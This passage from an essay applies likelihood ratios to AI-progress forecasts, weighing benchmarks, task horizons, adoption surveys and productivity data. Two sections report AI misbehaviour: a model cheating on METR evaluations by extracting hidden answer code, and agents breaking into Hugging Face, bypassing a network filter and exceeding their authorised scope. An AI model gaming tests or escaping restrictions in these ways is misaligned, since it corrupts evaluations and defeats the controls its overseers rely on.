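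They list several measures of support that compare the posterior with the prior. One, which they name after Ellery Eells, is the difference P(C | E) − P(C). Another, named after Keynes, is the logarithm of P(C | E) / P(C). These do not always agree with each other or with the likelihood ratio:

| Change in probability | Likelihood ratio | Difference | Log of posterior / prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
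| 0.50 to 0.561 | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 to 0.999 | 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first two rows have the same likelihood ratio, but the evidence in the second row looks several times stronger by the other two measures. It even scores higher on the logarithmic measure (in natural logarithms) than the evidence in the third row, which has a ratio of 111. This happens because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. Humphreys and Jacobs describe the same effect for a type of clue that researchers rarely find unless the hypothesis is true. Such a clue shifts beliefs most when the prior is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

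A measure of how far beliefs moved can be useful for deciding where to search, as in AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for hypotheses worth testing in scientific datasets. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, ask a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after it sees the results of an analysis. They count the result as a surprise only if the model's average belief crosses a threshold, typically 0.5. Neither a move from 0.90 to 0.92 nor one from 0.90 to 0.999 would qualify.

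The likelihood ratio is the better measure for comparing kinds of evidence because it does not depend on a person's prior. If a forecaster reports only that she is now 92% confident in Gradual change, a reader with a different prior can't tell whether to change his own estimate. If she reports a ratio of 1.28, he can multiply his own odds by it. Fairfield and Charman recommend reporting ratios for this reason, and they expect that people who cannot agree on a posterior may still agree on which hypothesis the evidence favors.

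## What technical evidence can show

Researchers track AI progress mainly through capability indices, task horizons, individual benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) and the computing power developers use for training. These measures all describe the past, while the hypotheses Slowdown, Gradual change and Rapid change concern the years to 2029. Fast growth up to late 2026 cannot refute Slowdown, which only requires growth to fall later. It is still evidence against Slowdown, because many possible causes of a slowdown, such as a shortage of training data, would probably set in gradually and have left some trace by now.

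### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one score per model, using at least four results for each. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them, so it can compare models that took different tests. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

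In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older type, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that scores began rising faster in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The trend held into the autumn of 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's model 166 points, which is 16 more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier, or a gain of about 15 a year.

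Newer models have come out since. Anthropic announced its next model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first on a different index and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than the GPT-6 Astra of early September. There is no sign of a pause, although a point on this index is not equivalent to a point on Epoch's.

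A slowdown would take time to show up in the index. The 90% intervals for two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, are about five and three points wide, or roughly two to four months of progress at the current pace. If growth had halved in September 2026, the best score would be less than two points below its trend by December.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. A higher score is still evidence of a better model, but "growth has halved" may be true on one scale and false on another. Slowdown is defined by a rate, so anyone who uses it as a hypothesis has to name the scale in advance.

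METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment, Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change in the rate. The case for acceleration depends on unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up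 with its competitors, which does not speed up the frontier.

### Task horizons

METR's task lengths, which appeared in the first section, are what *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calls a 50% time horizon. To find it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β), so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

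METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and estimated that models' time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old tasks. Although the models themselves had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the revision, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, so the choice of tasks alone makes the doubling time uncertain by about a fifth.

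One argument for a coming slowdown is consistent with all of this growth. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a low base. Once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, which the post predicts will happen in 2026 or 2027, growth should slow. If growth fell all the way back to 3 times a year, the doubling time would be 2.1 times as long, just enough to count as Slowdown under the definition used here.

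METR may not be able to tell whether this has happened. It treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), and the best models reached that range in the spring of 2026. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

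### Hard benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98%. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The best score when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored at least 62.7%.

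Steady growth can also produce these jumps, which look like sudden acceleration. As models improve, a benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while almost every problem is too hard, climbing steeply through the middle, and flattening when few problems remain. Benchmark designers also choose problems that current models fail, so a new benchmark starts at the bottom of the curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate (the best models score close to the maximum) within two years of release. Another saturated benchmark is therefore weaker evidence against Slowdown than the size of the jump suggests.

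### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For standard language models, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of words or word fragments in the training data. Leading developers rarely publish these quantities, so outsiders often estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year.

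Compute is useful to forecasters because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, it follows from hardware economics, and scaling laws have linked it to performance with some regularity. But compute is only an input, so developers could keep adding it for a year or two while each addition improved performance less, and that would be Slowdown. Epoch AI uses statistical models to estimate how much of the gains came from more compute and how much from better software. Forecasters need that split because growth that depends mainly on compute will slow if money, chips or electricity run short.

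### Likelihoods under the three hypotheses

The following likelihoods are judgements, chosen to show how the reasoning works.

| Result by late 2026 | Slowdown | Gradual change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index still rising by 14 points a year or more | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Task horizon still doubling every few months when last measurable | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Hard benchmarks close to saturation in about a year | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
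| Developers still adding compute quickly | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pace at one leading company roughly doubled | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The 0.21 is a weighted average over two versions of Slowdown. In the early version, growth was already fading by 2026, and the index had only a 0.05 chance of staying on trend. In the late version, something such as a collapse in investment stops progress in 2027 or later. Until then the world looks the same as under Gradual change, so the index had a 0.85 chance of staying on trend. If the early version has 80% of Slowdown's probability, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21.

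The index alone favors Gradual change over Slowdown by about 4 to 1. It favors Gradual change by 17 to 1 over the early version of Slowdown, in which the slowdown has already begun, and this is strong evidence against that version. It is no evidence against a slowdown that hasn't begun yet. Someone who thinks the two versions are equally likely would get a likelihood of 0.45 for Slowdown, and the overall ratio would drop from about 4 to 1.9. Most of the disagreement about how far benchmarks count against Slowdown is probably about how likely each version is.

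Gradual change and Rapid change are much harder to tell apart, because no benchmark measures the economic growth that distinguishes them. In the first four rows, the ratio of Rapid to Gradual never exceeds 1.13. It is 1.4 in the last row because a real acceleration would be more typical of Rapid change. The cause of the acceleration also matters, since progress driven by AI labour might reinforce itself, while an acceleration driven by spending lasts only as long as budgets can keep rising. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that AI's help with research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

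Even people impressed by METR's findings do not consider them conclusive. Tom Davidson, whose priors appeared earlier, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he updated only moderately towards progress continuing to accelerate afterwards, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back.

Tests on real work somewhat favour Gradual change. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its index. Naam calculates that horizons projected from index scores are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at recent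 rates, so the gap alone does not rule out Rapid change before 2029. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, which would mean that progress is slower on real tasks than on benchmarks. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

### Scoring choices

METR (2026) had difficulty measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

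The horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at METR's fast doubling time of 89 days.

The best horizon in February was about twelve hours. On the strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol showed no growth in four months, which would be mild evidence for Slowdown. On the intermediate scoring, the horizon doubled about every seven weeks, which would favour Rapid change. A forecaster who picks one figure is choosing which hypothesis to support. It is better to treat the whole spread of figures as the evidence and estimate how probable it was under each hypothesis. If METR would have found much the same spread whether growth was stalling or speeding up, the likelihood ratio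 is close to 1, and the result should hardly change anyone's probabilities.

### Test set-up

A harness is the software that presents a test's tasks to a model, stores earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers.

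Both scores are genuine. The higher one, 99.9%, indicates what a customer might get from Astra together with its maker's software. The lower one, about 63%, is better for measuring a trend, because other models took the test under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, by the ARC Prize Foundation's count, so the best score under those conditions rose by about 33 points in six weeks. The change of harness added another 37. Anyone who compared the July score with Astra's 99.9% would wrongly attribute more than half of the gain to a better model.

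This fault affects the choice between hypotheses less than METR's scoring problem did. A rise from 30% to either 62.7% or 99.9% is improbable if growth had already faded, so the case against an early slowdown holds either way. Neither figure helps much to distinguish Gradual from Rapid change. The benchmark's organisers stress that its closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world, where the economic effects would have to occur.

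### Broken items and ceilings

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, with hidden tests that check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the hidden tests might score only about 84%. Flawed tests could therefore keep a series of models near 80%, and this could be mistaken for evidence of Slowdown.

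OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Memorised answers raise scores and make progress look faster than it is. The two faults distort scores in opposite directions but will cancel out only by luck, and a forecaster who knows of both should move the likelihoods under all three hypotheses closer together. Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily help, and OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in June 2026, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

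A benchmark without any errors still loses its value once models approach 100%. Suppose that a year of continued growth adds 2 to a model's log odds of solving a typical problem (in natural logarithms), and a year at half that rate adds 1. The scores after a year would be:

| Score now | After a year at half the rate | After a year of continued growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 98% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

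The two futures differ by about 24 points on a benchmark where models now score 20%, but by only 0.4 points on one where they score 98%. That is less than a single problem on the 43-problem version of FrontierMath Tier 4. A near-perfect score on the second benchmark next year will be almost certain under Slowdown, Gradual change and Rapid change, so its likelihood ratio will be close to 1. Scores on that benchmark were informative while they were rising to 98%, but further scores at that level provide little evidence about what comes next.

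Estimates built on nearly saturated tests are imprecise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the longest task the model can manage without writing out its reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, a range of almost three doublings. Even the bottom of that range is above the 7 minutes that the same researchers had thought models might pass by 2028. They therefore underestimated progress, but the range is too wide to show by how much.

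### Several scores from one model

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a dozen or more benchmark results at once. These results are correlated because the same training produced them all and a model that is better at one kind of problem is usually better at others, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. This correlation is why Epoch's index predicts individual benchmark results well, and someone who already knows a model's index score should seldom be surprised by its next result.

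Measures can also overlap in less obvious ways. Naam notes that, among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on Epoch's index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every four months or so, close to what METR measures directly. This agreement supports the arithmetic but is not separate evidence of fast growth. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate restates the index score in hours, so treating the two as separate evidence would be double counting. Similarly, one of the four measures Epoch AI tested for acceleration was a mathematics index that includes FrontierMath, whose results probably also feed into Epoch's general index.

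Scores in different fields add some information. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A forecaster who had seen only the mathematics scores would have overestimated Astra's lead. The dependence formula from the previous section can account for this partial overlap between scores.

Shared causes matter even more for the choice between hypotheses. Multiplying the ratios of Gradual change to Slowdown in all five rows of the earlier table gives about 91 to 1, but the true ratio cannot exceed 5. The late version of Slowdown makes up a fifth of that hypothesis, and under it all five results are as probable as under Gradual change. Together, the results are therefore at least a fifth as probable under Slowdown as under Gradual change. The index alone gave a ratio of 4, so the other four rows can raise it only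 to 5, and fifty more benchmarks would not raise it further. To get past that limit, a forecaster would need evidence about late slowdowns in particular, such as whether returns from reinforcement learning are shrinking or how long investors are prepared to keep paying for larger training runs.

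## What social and mixed evidence can show

Figures on adoption, employment, productivity and revenue help distinguish Gradual change from Rapid change in economic terms more directly than benchmarks do, although none of them measures economic growth itself. They are weaker evidence about Slowdown, because firms could keep adopting existing models for years after progress stalls.

### Adoption by firms

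The Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share using AI in any business function rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% at the end of July 2026 (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*), and reached 24.6% in early October. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Willison calculates that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October.

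Most firms are small, so counting each firm once understates how much of the workforce AI has reached. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI this way rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question, so joining the two series would show a surge in adoption that never happened.

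On 19 October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. In the next results, the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that answered either yes or no, the yes share rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the small drop in yes answers is poor evidence that adoption fell.

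People have read too much into such dips before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that use among the largest firms had fallen from around 14% to 12%. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Within a year the largest firms' share was rising steadily on the new question. A two-point dip in an experimental survey had a fair chance of appearing even if adoption was growing, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

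Estimates of adoption also depend on who answers the survey. A Federal Reserve note, Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), compares surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of firms and 41% of workers used AI. A third survey, of executives, implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's reasons for the spread include the unit of measurement, the framing of the question and possibly respondents' wish to look up to date. The figure was higher still in August 2026, when Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its own programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who signed up for a business course are hardly typical, and following the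 change within one series is safer than comparing levels across several.

Even a reliable adoption rate doesn't show how much firms use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

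McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026 covered the use of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The rise at large companies is probably somewhat more likely under Rapid change, though respondents decide for themselves what counts as "scaling".

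Generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. We would expect this pace under Gradual change, but it doesn't rule out Rapid change, which requires unusually large effects by 2029, not unusually fast adoption in 2026.

### Employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

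The 19% is a relative gap, so we can infer little from it about whether jobs disappeared. If employment of young people in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, their employment in the exposed ones would have shrunk by 11%, since 1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89. If it had grown by 25% in the less exposed occupations, it would have grown by about 1% in the exposed ones.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. Many of the exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from home, and employers who find it hard to train beginners remotely might hire fewer of them even without AI. The timing gives this explanation some support. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found a similar decline in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year.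 But the gap has widened steadily since August 2025, well after working from home became common, which is easier to explain if AI is at least part of the cause.

Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment, which is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted a programming job but took one in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would favour Rapid change only slightly. Earlier technologies also closed some occupations to newcomers while total employment held up, so a gap of this kind is quite possible under Gradual change. It would be stronger evidence if employment, rather than growth, separated the two hypotheses.

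Few employers report that AI has changed their total employment so far. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26 about the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment over three years.

Businesses' expectations about AI have a mixed record. Businesses have become good at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed reports a comparison by the Bureau of Economic Analysis in which just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Their predictions about jobs have been much less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, about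 twice the share that reported a reduction in 2026. This year 39% expect a reduction. If the same ratio holds, about 20% will report one in 2027.

### From code to economic output

A better model may let a programmer write code faster, but colleagues still have to review the code, the company has to turn it into a product, and customers have to want the product. Software is the best place to study these steps because almost all of them leave a record.

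*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

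At one company, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' preferred estimate, which removes anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is that AI was associated with a 46% increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Still, the same data yield anything from a modest improvement to a doubling, depending on how much of the rise one attributes to AI.

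The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But He and colleagues regard the company as a favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools, and they advise treating its results as an upper bound. Much of the world's software is also old, and the gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

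Review then became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. AI-written code can also take humans longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI system had written the code.

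Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

| Step | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Coding activity (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) | up by as much as 180% |
| Submitting code | Pull requests per developer (He and colleagues) | up 109%, or 46% in the preferred estimate |
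| Releasing a product | Software releases (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) | up 30% |
| Reaching users | Downloads (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) | no matching rise |
| Company output | Sales per employee over three years (Yotzov and colleagues) | up 0.29% |

The last figure comes from a Japanese summary of the executive survey, @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The rows describe different people and periods, so multiplying them together would be invalid. But the sharp drop from coding to releases occurs within a single study.

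Some of this shrinkage is simple arithmetic. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − s) + s / k]

A 180% increase in coding means k is 2.8. With s at 0.36, the formula gives 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. If this explanation is right, even instant coding could raise releases by at most 56%, because 1 / 0.64 = 1.56. AI could exceed that limit only by speeding up the other 64% of the work, such as design, review and testing.

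This is close to the main difference between Gradual change and Rapid change, which is whether the slow steps stay slow and hold back the rest or AI takes them over one after another. The shift to automated review at He and colleagues' company could be an early example of AI taking over a slow step, or it could mean that overworked reviewers let code pass with little scrutiny. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how well the added code works over several years.

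Profits have not followed adoption so far. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their company's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% said AI had a significant impact and accounted for at least 5% of profit. That share was also flat, which suggests that the unchanged overall share isn't hiding larger gains at companies that already had some.

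Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a similar figure for OpenAI in late September. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Customers who pay such sums presumably expect something in return, so revenue is better evidence of demand than survey answers. But it measures what customers spend on AI rather than what they gain from it. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one coding tool rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to only 1.7 times their earlier level.

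### Lag

Small economic effects in 2026 fit Gradual change, but they also fit the early stages of Rapid change, because new technologies take time to raise productivity. In research cited by He and colleagues, the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff. Their own case shows a similar but shorter delay. Three months after adopting AI, developers produced about 1.5 times as much as before, and they did not reach twice their earlier output until the ninth month.

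The data also arrive late. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the winter of 2025–26 about the previous three years, so their answers mostly concern models now well out of date. The payroll records stop in June 2026. If we set these figures beside the autumn's benchmark scores, we are comparing the effects of old models with the abilities of new ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Rapid change has two equally likely versions, one with a short lag and one with a long lag. The chance of seeing no large effects by now was 30% under the short lag and 90% under the long lag, so the likelihood under Rapid change is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. If the likelihood under Gradual change is 0.95, the absence of large effects favours Gradual change by about 1.6 to 1. Someone who considered only the long-lag version of Rapid change would get a ratio of about 1.06 to 1 and would hardly update.

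This explanation for slow adoption cannot be used indefinitely, because Rapid change requires growth to average more than 4% over two years, and the latest years that can count are 2028 and 2029. If growth in 2028 is 2.5%, it would have to exceed 5.5% in 2029. So weak productivity figures mean little today, but the same figures in early 2029 would be strong evidence against Rapid change.

Firms' plans do not point to such a surge. @IT reports that American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, or less than 0.8 points a year. That would push output growth past 4% a year only if it were already above 3.2%. But these executives are planning for the AI they know about. Similarly, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most firms that don't use AI say it does not apply to their business.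 Even if that is true of today's models, it may not be true of those released in 2028.

### Companies' reports about themselves

The research-first version of Rapid change, in which AI speeds up AI research before it transforms other industries, would show up inside the laboratories long before it appeared in the Census Bureau's survey. Unfortunately, most of the evidence of what happens there comes from the laboratories themselves.

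In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace.

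The share of code written by AI can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written reached about 90%, but output grew by much less than that might suggest. An outside count also suggests that Anthropic's share is a poor guide to everybody else's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests. This doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, because the count misses any AI use that leaves no trace and open-source projects differ from a leading laboratory.

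A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much its models do. But Anthropic also has a reason to play it down, since evidence of runaway acceleration could attract regulators' attention. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so its finding that the share of companies with a profit effect had not grown is more credible than a finding of a sharp rise would have been. Individual users have no product to sell but can still be wrong. He et al. cite early studies in which developers liked their AI tools even though the tools had little or no measurable effect.

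A forecaster can apply the reliability discount described earlier to the 26% figure. Suppose that a fully reliable measure would have shown such a rise with probability 0.5 under Rapid change and 0.25 under Gradual change, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that Anthropic's measure is reliable, and that if it isn't, it would show such a rise with probability 0.4 under either hypothesis. The likelihoods then become 0.46 and 0.31, and the ratio drops to about 1.5. The forecaster should also not treat this evidence as independent of METR's October assessment, because both concern the same company's research.

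### The training pauses of 2026

Some actions, such as OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, are hard to interpret because they have several causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after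 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI's pause seems to favour Slowdown because a pause slows progress. But OpenAI paused because its systems had become capable enough to do damage, and this seems to favour continued growth. Which effect is larger depends on what the forecaster has already taken into account.

Suppose that systems as capable as these had a 0.9 chance of existing by 2026 under Gradual change, but only a 0.4 chance under Slowdown, since in some versions progress would already have faded. If such systems exist, a pause has a probability of 0.5 under Gradual change and 0.6 under Slowdown, where companies may be more willing to stop or governments more willing to make them. Without such systems, the probability is 0.05 under both. Someone who had seen no benchmark results and heard only about the pause would calculate:

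Under Gradual change: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455

Under Slowdown: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27

The pause would favour Gradual change by 1.7 to 1. But a forecaster who has already taken the benchmark scores into account knows that the capable systems exist. For her the ratio is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, so the pause slightly favours Slowdown. If she used 1.7 as well as the benchmark scores, she would count the systems' capability twice.

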